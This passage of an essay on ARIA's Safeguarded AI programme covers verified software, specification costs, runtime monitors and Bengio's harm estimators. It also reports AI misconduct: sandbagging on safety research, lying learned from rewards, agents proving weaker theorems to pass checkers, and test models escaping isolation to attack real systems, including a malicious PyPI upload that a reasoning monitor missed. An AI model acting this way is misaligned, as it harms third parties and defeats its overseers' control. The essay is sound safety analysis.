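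Applications for that money were about to close when Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose nobody. The technology chief asked what would happen if they stopped. Dalrymple says he hadn't thought of this option, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA announced the decision in November 2025 and moved the money into tooling.

The tooling includes both theory and a new kind of database for proofs. ARIA explains in its 2026 thesis that existing proof software was designed for human users, who work slowly and in small numbers. In the new design, each AI agent has its own copy of the database and can explore a line of argument without waiting for the others. Anyone who adds a theorem has to supply a proof, and the system checks the addition without rechecking everything else. If two agents' changes conflict, the system reports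 which condition they violate, whereas ordinary version control shows only which lines differ. Dalrymple calls the first implementation Kolm and wants it to exchange results with Lean.

The Fermat project shows why this could be useful, since its agents succeeded only once they had a shared graph of theorems. But it also shows that an AI company will build such a platform itself when it needs one. ARIA dropped the machine learning strand because it expected the capability to arrive anyway, and the same reasoning may therefore apply to some of the database work. It applies much less to the mathematics of world models, which no AI company has an obvious reason to fund.

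ARIA next cancelled the second round of physical applications. Existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open chat service, which made sense if the most dangerous models might never become openly available. ARIA concluded that AI progress had falsified that hypothesis. This mattered because a gatekeeper can't restrain someone who has another way to use the same model. ARIA's explanation has nothing to do with specifications or world models.

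ARIA had wanted its demonstrations to build an international consensus that powerful AI should only operate through gatekeepers. The May 2026 thesis gives ARIA's growing doubt that this consensus would form in time as a further reason for the change. Dalrymple argues more bluntly that China's leaders won't agree to slow down. He cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Even if the project fails, he argues, they have enough reason to believe in it to reject a slowdown. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations, since both could go on racing under such a deal. That would fall well short of his original plan, under which every developer with dangerous amounts of computing power had to adopt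 his method or an equally safe one.

### Why software, and why HACMS

ARIA's model for the new phase is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams put formally verified software, including seL4, into the control systems of real vehicles. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that professional attackers then tried and failed to break the verified flight-control software, even on a helicopter that carries a pilot. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

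HACMS is a useful precedent for ARIA because it combined a proof with an independent attack. The attackers tested on a working vehicle whether the specification covered what mattered, which the proof could not do. But the exercise only tested software under attack, so nobody had to model storms or pilots' mistakes.

ARIA believes that proof could give defenders the advantage in this domain. Today, defenders have to secure every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. AI that finds bugs helps both sides. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs, and defenders find and fix 90 of them. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining ten, independently, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Defenders also have to install their fixes on systems that can't easily stop running, which gives attackers more time.

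A proof could change this, and ARIA argues for it roughly as follows:

1. In what it calls "pure cyber", an attacker can only send bits to a system over a network or some other connection.
2. Such an attack succeeds by getting the code to do something its designers didn't intend.
3. The possible behaviours of code are bounded, and people can in principle describe all of them.
4. If a proof shows that the code never leaves its permitted behaviours, the attacker has nothing left to find.

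The third step is where software differs from biology or a city's drains, because a program's environment is mostly other programs and a processor, all of which people designed. The fourth step holds only if the specification permits nothing harmful, and only down to the layer the proof covers. ARIA therefore wants teams to extend their proofs downwards, one layer at a time.

The definition of pure cyber excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with the supply chain or use physical side channels such as power consumption. ARIA cites estimates that cyberattacks cost the world about £5 trillion in 2020 and that 30 to 40 per cent of attack costs are pure cyber, or £1.5 trillion to £2 trillion. Preventing all of that would be an enormous benefit, but it would leave more than half the damage untouched, and some attackers would presumably switch to the methods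 that still work.

### Six weeks to build, one to attack

In May 2026, ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams that would use AI to build and verify security software good enough for real use. ARIA planned to fund between three and six "blue teams" to build software and one independent "red team" to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a declared specification. The red team watches throughout and then has one week to break it. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

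One of ARIA's example targets is a control system for a private network based on WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. The control system decides which devices may connect to each other and gives them the necessary keys. Under the specification, only authenticated and authorised devices can discover or reach the others, even when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. For instance, once a company withdraws a stolen laptop's permission, the thief must not be able to use old settings to reach the payroll server.

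People can state this property in a sentence or two, and an engineer can say what each term means. But the proof assumes that whoever issues identities does so correctly, so it doesn't cover a thief who persuades the help desk to approve a new laptop. It also assumes that WireGuard's encryption works, which ideally someone else has already verified.

ARIA keeps the cycles short because it doesn't know how large a system AI agents will be able to verify in a year. The teams set a new target every eight weeks. ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people, who would put in 12 to 24 person-weeks in six weeks, or about a quarter to half of a person-year. ARIA's figure for seL4 is 27 person-years, so verifying a system on that scale in one cycle would require cutting human effort by a factor of 50 to 100.

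Part of that saving is spent on the computing that takes the place of specialists. ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 a cycle for it. The schedule from September 2026 to November 2027 has room for about seven cycles, so computing could cost a team £1.4 million out of a grant of £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

The week of attacks is the most interesting part of the design because it is a form of validation. An attacker who gets in through a gap in the specification reveals an omission that proofs can't. In the physical world, collecting such evidence may take a season of rain or years of lorry journeys, but here it arrives every eight weeks. Dalrymple gave these faster feedback loops as one of his reasons for moving towards information technology.

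A week without a break-in is still limited evidence. If the attackers have a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious gap in any given week, they have a 70 per cent chance of missing it in the first week and about a 24 per cent chance of missing it for four weeks in a row, assuming the weeks are independent. Real attackers can take months. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which gives both outsiders and attackers more time to look for gaps.

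ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. Their targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. A team that began on 1 September would have finished its first cycle in late October and would now be near the end of its second period of building. ARIA's description of the projects gives their aims but no results from the red team. The best evidence that AI can do this kind of work therefore still comes from other projects, such as the verified xv6 kernel. The evidence that verified software withstands professional attackers comes from HACMS, where people wrote the proofs.

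### Dalrymple's change of mind

By May 2026, Dalrymple had become an adviser to the programme and Ammann its director. Dalrymple still favours formal tools, but he no longer sees them as the main reason to expect that AI will go well. He now puts more weight on the values of the AI systems.

In the dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss how davidad's views on AI risk changed. In about 2012 he wasn't worried about AI, because he thought that minds naturally tend towards certain good values. He changed his mind after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. It had become a formidable strategist without acquiring anything like wisdom, so a dangerous AI with a narrow goal now seemed possible to him. His view changed again in the year or so before the dialogue.

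His new argument starts from how language models learn. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, and he thinks this gives it a fairly good understanding of what it means to be good or wise. Programs trained only to win, like AlphaGo's successors, never had this starting point. Later training can build on the language model's understanding, particularly if an AI that already has decent values judges the model's answers. He claims that current systems are "in the right basin", meaning that even if they have flaws, their values will probably get better as they improve themselves and their successors.

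In the dialogue he put the remaining risk at 5 to 8 per cent, which he called unacceptable. In the later podcast he put the probability of disaster below 5 per cent.

The evidence for this is hard to assess. Much of it comes from his own long conversations with successive models, and he says he can't transfer it to anyone else. A model that has read what people consider wise could give wise answers without acting on them when it matters. OpenAI found evidence against this view in a controlled comparison, where one of its models covertly did worse work on safety research. His account of training could be right about only some models, which would not be reassuring if the others are also powerful.

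His new view also conflicts with what he said in 2025. When ARIA dropped the machine learning strand, he hoped that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's proof tools, because a checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he now advises companies against reinforcement learning with automatically verified rewards, which he blames for making one of OpenAI's models lie habitually. The two positions could be reconciled if models learn to deceive when they succeed in fooling the grader, since a proof checker is very hard to fool. But a model can still pass the checker by proving something weaker than what people wanted, as several agents have done.

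Dalrymple's optimism also weakens the agreement he hoped for in his original thesis. There he modelled the agreement as a game, assuming a 50 per cent chance that mainstream AI ends in an accident. With the same payoffs and a 5 per cent chance, the agreement is stable only if the verified route takes about a year. He accepts this implication, and says that coordination would be easy if everyone knew the risk was 50 per cent or more, but that the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024.

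So he now wants to use formal methods differently. He expects both trustworthy and rogue AI systems, and he wants the trustworthy ones to form a coalition. They would use ARIA's tools to prove things to each other, such as that a piece of software contains no hidden attack. This needs far less specification than the gatekeeper plan, because two systems exchanging software don't have to agree on what counts as harm to humanity. But the coalition plan requires enough AI systems to be trustworthy, which none of its certificates establish.

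Dalrymple still considers the stricter approach technically possible. People would keep a superintelligent AI in a secure container and give it only problems with a single correct answer. For a protective mask, the specification would fix the cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design satisfied them all. The AI would have to prove that its design is the only one that does, so it would have no freedom to hide a message or a weakness in it. Dalrymple estimates that tasks people could specify this way generate between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP.

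### Did progress vindicate the bet?

On one reading, the changes at ARIA are a success story. Dalrymple bet that AI would learn to do formal work, and it learned so fast that he could return the money meant for teaching it. His forecast of 5 to 10 years looks much better than Leahy's 30 to 60, at least for proofs. Cybersecurity would then be the most urgent place to use the new ability, since AI is also making attacks easier.

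A sceptic can see the same events as a retreat. The original programme was supposed to show that people could specify safety in the physical world, and ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have taken this further. It moved instead to a field where specifications and world models already took the least effort to produce, because one sentence can express a useful requirement and the environment is mostly other people's code.

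ARIA's decision on the machine learning strand was based on a judgement about AI's abilities, which has held up for proofs and drafting. The cancellation of the physical round doesn't show whether world models are too much work to build, because ARIA stopped before anyone had tried to certify a controller for a real grid or supply chain. HASH's interviews do suggest that the physical projects would have been slow, and ARIA says it needed results sooner.

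ARIA's goal has shrunk. Verified software can stop an AI from breaking into a water company, but it doesn't show that an AI running the water company will do no harm. Dalrymple concedes that to prevent the deployment of an extremely dangerous superintelligence, the original strategy "would need to have been ready now". The fast progress that made proofs easier to write also left less time to finish the world models. Frontier models provide the ability to write proofs but also create much of the danger, so faster progress helps the plan only if the difficulty of writing proofs was holding it back.

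ARIA's 2026 thesis still includes the physical world, with energy, transport, medical devices and supply chains listed as later targets. ARIA is also considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends in December 2027, when the first world-modelling tools are due, so others will have to do most of the testing on real power grids and supply chains.

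## What remains of the strategies if specification stays expensive

AI-written specifications still leave things out, and nobody has yet certified a controller for a real grid or supply chain. Anyone who funds this work therefore has to ask what it would be worth if the bet only partly pays off. Assume that AI goes on writing cheap proofs for software with clear requirements. Specification could then develop in three ways:

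- It stays expensive everywhere. People still write and check nearly every requirement and world model themselves.
- It becomes cheap for software but not for the physical and social world. AI can specify a payment system in a day, but a model of a river or an epidemic still takes years of measurement.
- It becomes cheap to draft but not to validate. AI writes a plausible specification for anything in an afternoon, and people need as long as ever to find out whether it is right.

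### How much each case would save

The cost shares below are invented for illustration. Proof gets the largest share for software because of projects like seL4, where Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that each line of code took half a person-day to prove. Modelling gets the largest share for a physical plant because it dominates the cost of control projects.

| Project | Proof | Drafting specifications and models | Validation |
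|---|---|---|---|
| Software component | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Controller for a physical plant | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Suppose AI makes every part it can do 100 times cheaper and leaves the rest alone. With the saving formula from the seL4 example, the whole project becomes cheaper by these factors:

| Case | Software component | Physical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive everywhere | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Cheap for software only | 100 | 1.4 |
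| Cheap to draft, not to validate | 9.2 | 3.3 |

The software gets nearly five times cheaper even if specification doesn't improve. The plant never gets more than 3.3 times cheaper. If only drafting becomes cheap, validation makes up 92 per cent of the remaining cost for the software and 98 per cent for the plant.

### What survives of each strategy

| Case | Gatekeeper plan | Provably safe systems | Software hardening |
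|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive everywhere | Single installations with a short requirement and a safe state to fall back on | Rules about one device, such as the off switch | Widely shared components, and properties that are the same for every program |
| Cheap for software only | AI that only writes or repairs software | Rules about one device and the software on it; tamper-proofing and DNA stay expensive | Nearly all of it, including requirements specific to one program |
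| Cheap to draft, not to validate | Certificates for almost anything, few of which deserve trust | Rules that millions of devices share, so that one audit serves them all | Components that a red team can attack soon after each draft |

The gatekeeper plan loses the most. ARIA (2024) gave two examples when it announced the plan, balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials, and neither would get the promised guarantee in any of the three cases.

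Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal does better where one specification serves many devices. If auditing the off switch takes 1,000 hours and 10 million chips use it, that is about a third of a second of human time per chip. A specification for one town's drains might take as many hours and serve only that town.

Making specifications easier to draft without making them easier to validate could even do harm. While specifications are hard to produce, an operator who wants a certificate for a power grid can't get one, and knows the grid is uncertified. If AI can draft everything in an afternoon, the operator gets a valid proof about a model that nobody has audited, and may remove the human supervisors because of it.

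### Ways to need less specification

One way to avoid much of the work of writing specifications is to prove properties that every program should have, such as memory safety. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory that it has no right to use. This definition is the same for a web browser as for a hospital database, so specialists can write it once per programming language.

Isolation is similar. A commenter on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 essay advising philanthropists, proposes this specification for a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted programs): "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it". If the proof starts from a model of the processor, people don't have to audit a specification of the operating system in between, just as they didn't have to audit the agents' intermediate specifications for xv6.

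General properties don't specify what a particular program should do. A memory-safe payroll program can still pay the wrong people. A sandbox that runs nothing meets the commenter's specification, and so does one that lets a program read a secret and send it over the network. The commenter concedes that the specification is useless on its own, and suggests also proving that the modified system behaves the same as ordinary Linux on almost all inputs.

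That second proof uses an older program as the specification. For example, a bank replacing a 40-year-old program that calculates interest could require the new one to give the same result for every account. Nobody would have to write down the rules, which is a great advantage because often nobody knows them all. The essay describes how the requirements of old software are scattered across emails, bug reports and even tweets, and how its operators may not know everything it does.

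Any specification drawn from old code carries over the code's mistakes unless someone lists the permitted differences, and that list is itself a specification. The proof also needs a precise definition of the old programming language. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that old languages may lack one, and gives COBOL, which is still common, as its example.

Adam Chlipala, one of the researchers the essay recommends, replied that recovering old requirements won't matter much in the long term. Suppose a nuclear power station needs new control software, and the engineers who understood the old software have retired. Chlipala expects AI to redesign the whole station instead, using a simpler specification based on the real goal of producing electricity safely. This would remove many internal requirements, but it would replace the problem of specifying software with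 that of specifying a reactor, which is worse if AI makes only software easy to specify.

Published standards contain specifications that experts have already debated. ARIA suggests SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, as one target. It calls SSH the skeleton key to virtually all server infrastructure, and a single bug can give attackers full control of millions of machines. The SSH standards describe how the two computers exchange data, how users prove who they are and how several connections share one link. A team could formalise these documents once and use the result to verify any SSH server.

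But protocol standards describe how two machines communicate, and a flaw can lie elsewhere. In regreSSHion, a 2024 bug that ARIA cites, the server mishandled its own timer for slow logins. ARIA therefore also wants teams to verify how the server handles such interruptions, which they would have to specify themselves. Processor standards contain ambiguous prose. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* counts dozens of incompatible formalisations of C and related concepts, so a team may be unable to reuse even a finished formal specification from another team.

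Designers can also restrict an AI system to a short list of actions. In a clinical trial, an AI might assign each patient to one of three doses that an ethics committee has approved. The specification then requires only that every patient gets one of these doses, so nobody has to model how an unapproved dose would affect the body. But harm can come from a pattern of permitted actions, and the committee's approval of the three doses doesn't cover every way of assigning them. With 200 patients there are 3²⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 10⁹⁵, and some of them give the highest dose to all the frailest patients.

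### A monitor and a backup controller

For physical systems, the most promising method comes from ARIA's original thesis, in which a simpler backup controller can always take over from the AI. ARIA's 2026 thesis keeps this idea, with a proof that covers the main controller, a runtime monitor and the backup together, so engineers can leave the AI itself unverified.

For the storm-water tank, the main controller could be a neural network that decides when to open the valve. The backup can do only one thing, which is to close it. The monitor measures the water level every tenth of a minute and hands over to the backup if the level is 8.4 m or more. The proof goes as follows:

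1. If the monitor leaves the AI in charge, the level at that moment is below 8.4 m.
2. The level can rise by at most 0.1 m before the next measurement, so it is then below 8.5 m.
3. If the backup takes over at that point, the valve shuts within 1.5 minutes, during which the level rises by at most 1.5 m.
4. The level therefore stays below 10 m, and the tank doesn't overflow.

No step of the proof involves the neural network, so the proof would be the same if the network had a billion parameters or a saboteur had trained it. Engineers therefore don't have to divide the network's possible inputs into an impossible number of cells, and need only a proof about two small programs and a one-line specification.

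The strategies still need the world model. If the water rises at 1.5 m a minute, it can go from 8.4 m to 10.8 m before the valve shuts. An alarm for measurements that contradict the model can come too late, because if the storm begins when the level is 8.3 m, the water still reaches 10.55 m even if the valve starts closing at once.

The method also requires a safe state that the backup can reach. A cold store can switch to ordinary refrigeration and a lift can stop at the next floor, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air and a surgical robot can't safely let go mid-operation. For a power grid, the backup might have to cut off some customers, which prevents a collapse but harms anyone who depends on a ventilator at home. Once an AI has sent a false warning to a million people, a backup controller can't undo that. So a monitor can preserve part of the gatekeeper plan for machinery, but hardly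 any of it for systems that act through people.

### Estimating harm instead of specifying it

When nobody can write a formal specification, an AI could estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. An ordinary estimate comes with no guarantee, but *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get one that holds under certain conditions.

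One approach starts with several theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A system that always acts on the most pessimistic theory's forecast never underestimates the risk, but it may also never do anything. It should therefore ignore theories that the evidence has made very implausible.

Suppose an AI wants to keep the tank's valve open for another minute, and there are three theories about the weather:

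| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rain | 70% | 0.1% |
| Heavy rain | 25% | 1% |
| Cloudburst | 5% | 50% |

The average chance of a flood, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 2.8 per cent. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. It then uses the highest risk forecast by any theory it has kept. With α at 10 per cent, it drops the cloudburst theory and estimates the risk at 1 per cent, but with α at 4 per cent, it keeps that theory and estimates the risk at 50 per cent. If the operator blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5 per cent, whether the valve stays open depends on α.

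Suppose the correct theory had probability P before any data came in. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method never drops that theory, so its estimate is never below the true risk. If the cloudburst theory is correct and started at 2 per cent, being 95 per cent sure requires α below 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent. If nobody thought of the correct theory, P is zero and the guarantee disappears, so the method shares the main weakness of a written world model.

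An experiment showed the method's drawback. A simulated agent could pull any of ten levers up to 25 times, and each pull gave a random reward. If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the agent had to balance reward against safety. With α near zero, the method blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near one, the method blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the theories, so the extra caution gained little in this game.

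Scaling this up is an open problem. A complete theory of the real world is too large to compute with, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true but have no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory. Most of the training text is presented to the predictor as claims somebody made, rather than as facts. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why they wrote it, and a false belief is a better explanation than a flat Earth. Developers never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so training does not push it toward steering events.

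A guardrail then compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds it. It measures the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If an answer raises p from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the log-odds rise by 0.69. If another answer raises p from 50 to 55 per cent, they rise by only 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first answer and allow the second, although the second raises the probability of harm by 500 times as much. An operator would have to account for this when choosing the threshold.

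The main theorem puts an upper limit of R × C on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause harm despite the guardrail. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the data equally well, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, because causing a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors and training doesn't select for them, but it doesn't measure either number for a real system.

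This guarantee concerns how the predictor is produced, and it covers less than a guarantee that no harm will occur. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, or people misusing a sound predictor. It holds relative to what the data support, which may differ from the truth. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, just as a backup controller needs a safe state.

Somebody also still has to choose what counts as harm. They can describe it in ordinary language, and the predictor can allow for several interpretations, which avoids most of the formal drafting. But Bengio and colleagues do not solve the problem of how to choose. They say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", and argue that theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it.

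Learned theories replace the written world model of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a description of harm replaces its formal specification, and a probability estimate replaces its proof. The operator gains coverage of situations that nobody could have formalised, but loses a model that experts can read and a certificate that a small program can check. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one of several partly independent controls. Before an agent can install a software patch, for example, the predictor estimates the consequences, the system compares them with fixed thresholds, and other safeguards also check the patch.

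### Hardening without a guarantee about the world

Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer, also wants formal methods to be one layer of several. Every proof leaves gaps, so Dougherty compares verified software to a slice of Swiss cheese, which has holes but can stop what gets through the holes in other slices. Dougherty says Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world.

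Dougherty proposes hardening infrastructure so that an escaped AI would find it harder to take over power grids and servers. The plan would also put AI systems behind verified interfaces that accept only proof-carrying code. Dougherty admits that a superintelligence could probably still get out. The plan relies on AI becoming very good at proofs well before it becomes that dangerous, and this part of the forecast looks accurate so far.

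The plan depends much less on specification than the gatekeeper does, but it needs proofs to take a manageable amount of work. In *please measure verification burden*, Dougherty asks researchers to publish the ratio of the effort spent proving a program correct to the effort spent writing it. Proving seL4 correct took 20 person-years and writing it took 4, a ratio of 5. Spiwack estimated a ratio of about 100 for his AI-written program. At a ratio of 5, a defender with 600 million tokens can spend 100 million writing code and still have enough to verify it. At a ratio of 100, the defender can spend only about 6 million on writing.

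People who oversee a powerful AI with weaker, trusted tools usually assume that they have less computing power than the AI. If they must also spend that computing power on proofs, they may run out. One solution is to make whoever wants to run the code pay for the proofs, as a bank's software supplier pays for security audits. Otherwise, Dougherty expects proofs to be used only in the narrowest and most critical places, such as the walls of a sandbox.

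It is also unclear how much hardening would achieve. Dougherty doubts that it is cost-effective, because popular open-source software is already fairly secure. The file-transfer tool curl had 23 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and many bugs are of no use to an attacker. But those counts include only the bugs people had found. ARIA's call for proposals reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser Firefox in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. These findings make the case for hardening stronger now than the curl figures suggest.

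In *patching all security relevant open source software*, Niplav estimated the cost of a simpler strategy, in which AI would find and fix most of the vulnerabilities in open-source software without proving anything correct. The median estimate is about $1.9 billion, mostly for AI tokens, with a 90 per cent range from $31 million to $168 billion. The mean is about $140 billion because the model includes a small chance of enormous costs. Niplav thinks these figures are probably too low because they leave out human reviewers, testing and bugs that arise only when programs interact.

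The range is too wide for the estimate to be much help with budgeting, but it does show that the job would cost far more than anyone now spends on such software. The EU's Next Generation Internet programme spent about €340 million on open-source projects between 2018 and 2025, and Google attracted notice by paying $600,000 for automated bug-hunting. Even $168 billion, though, is less than a tenth of the £1.5 trillion or more in annual damage that ARIA attributes to pure cyberattacks. Raising the money is hard because everyone benefits from safer software whether or not they pay for it. Volunteers who maintain old projects would also have to review a large number of patches, and some vulnerabilities are in hardware, where a patch may not exist.

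### What a proof about a sandbox leaves out

Several incidents in 2026 show how far a verified sandbox would have helped. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident with the same cause.

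Suppose the tests had run in a sandbox with a proof that no program inside can reach an address that the sandbox's settings forbid. The settings didn't forbid the internet, so the models could have done the same things and the theorem would still have been true. The mistake was assuming that the settings matched what Anthropic wanted. Trying to open a public web page from inside the sandbox before each test would have exposed the mistake in seconds.

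A proof might have been more useful to OpenAI, which disclosed in July that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. If the flaw was in code that a proof could have covered, verification would have removed it. Isolation was not part of the specification in another test, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

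The incidents are also relevant to learned estimates of harm. Anthropic first described its three cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI upload because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

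An averaging estimator could make a similar mistake. If it assigned a 5 per cent probability to the internet being real, and rated harm as almost certain in that case, it would put the risk of the upload at only about 5 per cent. The cautious method of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would treat the harm as almost certain, provided α was small enough to keep the theory that the internet was real. The method can be too cautious, but its caution would have been right here.

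### What to fund

The table rates the main investments by whether they would pay off in each case.

| Investment | Expensive everywhere | Cheap for software only | Cheap to draft, not to validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified sandboxes, login software and cryptography | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal models of processors and programming languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding bugs in proof checkers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
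| Red teams and tools for auditing specifications | Yes | Yes, mostly for physical systems | Yes, more than anything else |
| Monitors with backup controllers | Where a safe state exists | Where a safe state exists | Where a safe state exists |
| Learned estimates of harm | As a substitute for specifications | For the physical and social world | As a second opinion |
| Verified replacements for most old software | No | Yes | Only with a lot of human review |
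| Full gatekeepers for grids and supply chains | No | No | Rarely |

Proof checkers are an easy choice of what to verify, because every other proof depends on them. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that a test using a frontier AI model found confirmed bugs in four of five popular verification tools, and that these bugs could make the tools accept a false result. The essay recommends paying rewards for finding such bugs. Formal models of hardware are similarly basic, because every later proof can use a model once it exists. A commenter on the essay observes that nobody has released a complete one for any processor in production use.

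The essay advises against paying a few companies to generate verified replacements for popular software wholesale, because the AI agents wouldn't know what the old software was meant to do. That advice holds unless specifying software becomes cheap. The essay favours training people around the world and sending them to organisations that need help, such as hospitals and small banks. These people would be useful in all three cases, because someone has to find out what each organisation needs. Deployment also needs funding, because verified code has to be installed before it can protect anyone.

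If drafting becomes cheap and validation doesn't, most of the money should go to validation. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA set aside £2 million to £3 million of the £20 million (10 to 15 per cent) for the red team. The building teams also do some validation, but on the illustrative shares above, validation would eventually make up more than 90 per cent of the cost.

Full gatekeepers for physical systems would pay off only if specifications and world models became cheap for those systems too, which is a better outcome than any of the three cases. They could still be a good investment. Suppose £1 spent on a verified sandbox returns £3 whatever happens, and £1 spent on gatekeepers for power grids returns £20 if everything becomes cheap and nothing otherwise. The gatekeepers are then the better investment if the probability that everything becomes cheap is above 15 per cent. These returns are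 invented, and a funder would have to estimate the real ones. ARIA (2025) has reduced its exposure to this gamble by widening its tooling strand, originally meant for the control of physical systems, to include software, hardware and multi-agent systems.

Learned estimates of harm are a useful hedge because they are worth most where specification stays expensive, but they are not cheap to develop. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million when he discussed its plans in an interview with Wiblin in April 2026. Training a full-scale model would cost billions. LawZero could adapt existing models much sooner, but would lose the mathematical guarantees. A funder with a few million dollars could pay for small comparisons that test whether the method makes models more honest.

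Funders should be able to tell before long which of the three cases they are in. Dougherty's ratio would show only whether proofs are getting cheaper, because it takes the specification as given, so researchers should also publish how many hours people spend on each specification and how many faults turn up after they approve it. If AI drafts keep needing extensive rewriting, specification is still expensive. If the rewriting stops but review hours and later faults don't fall, only drafting has become cheap. If rewriting, review hours and later faults all fall for software, the money for replacing old programs becomes much easier to justify.

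ARIA's red team can supply some of this evidence every eight weeks. Its reports could record whether each successful attack exploited code outside the proof, a missing requirement or a false assumption about the system's environment. If the attacks exposed fewer missing requirements each cycle, even as the targets got harder, that would be a good sign for software. Benchmarks could also help if they include ambiguous requirements and code that keeps changing, as Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* recommends.

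For the physical world, a team's second installation will help show whether world models are taking less work to build. A team that certifies a controller for one cold store will have spent months on measurements and interviews. Progress would mean certifying a controller for another company's store in a few weeks, with the monitor there rarely detecting errors in the model.
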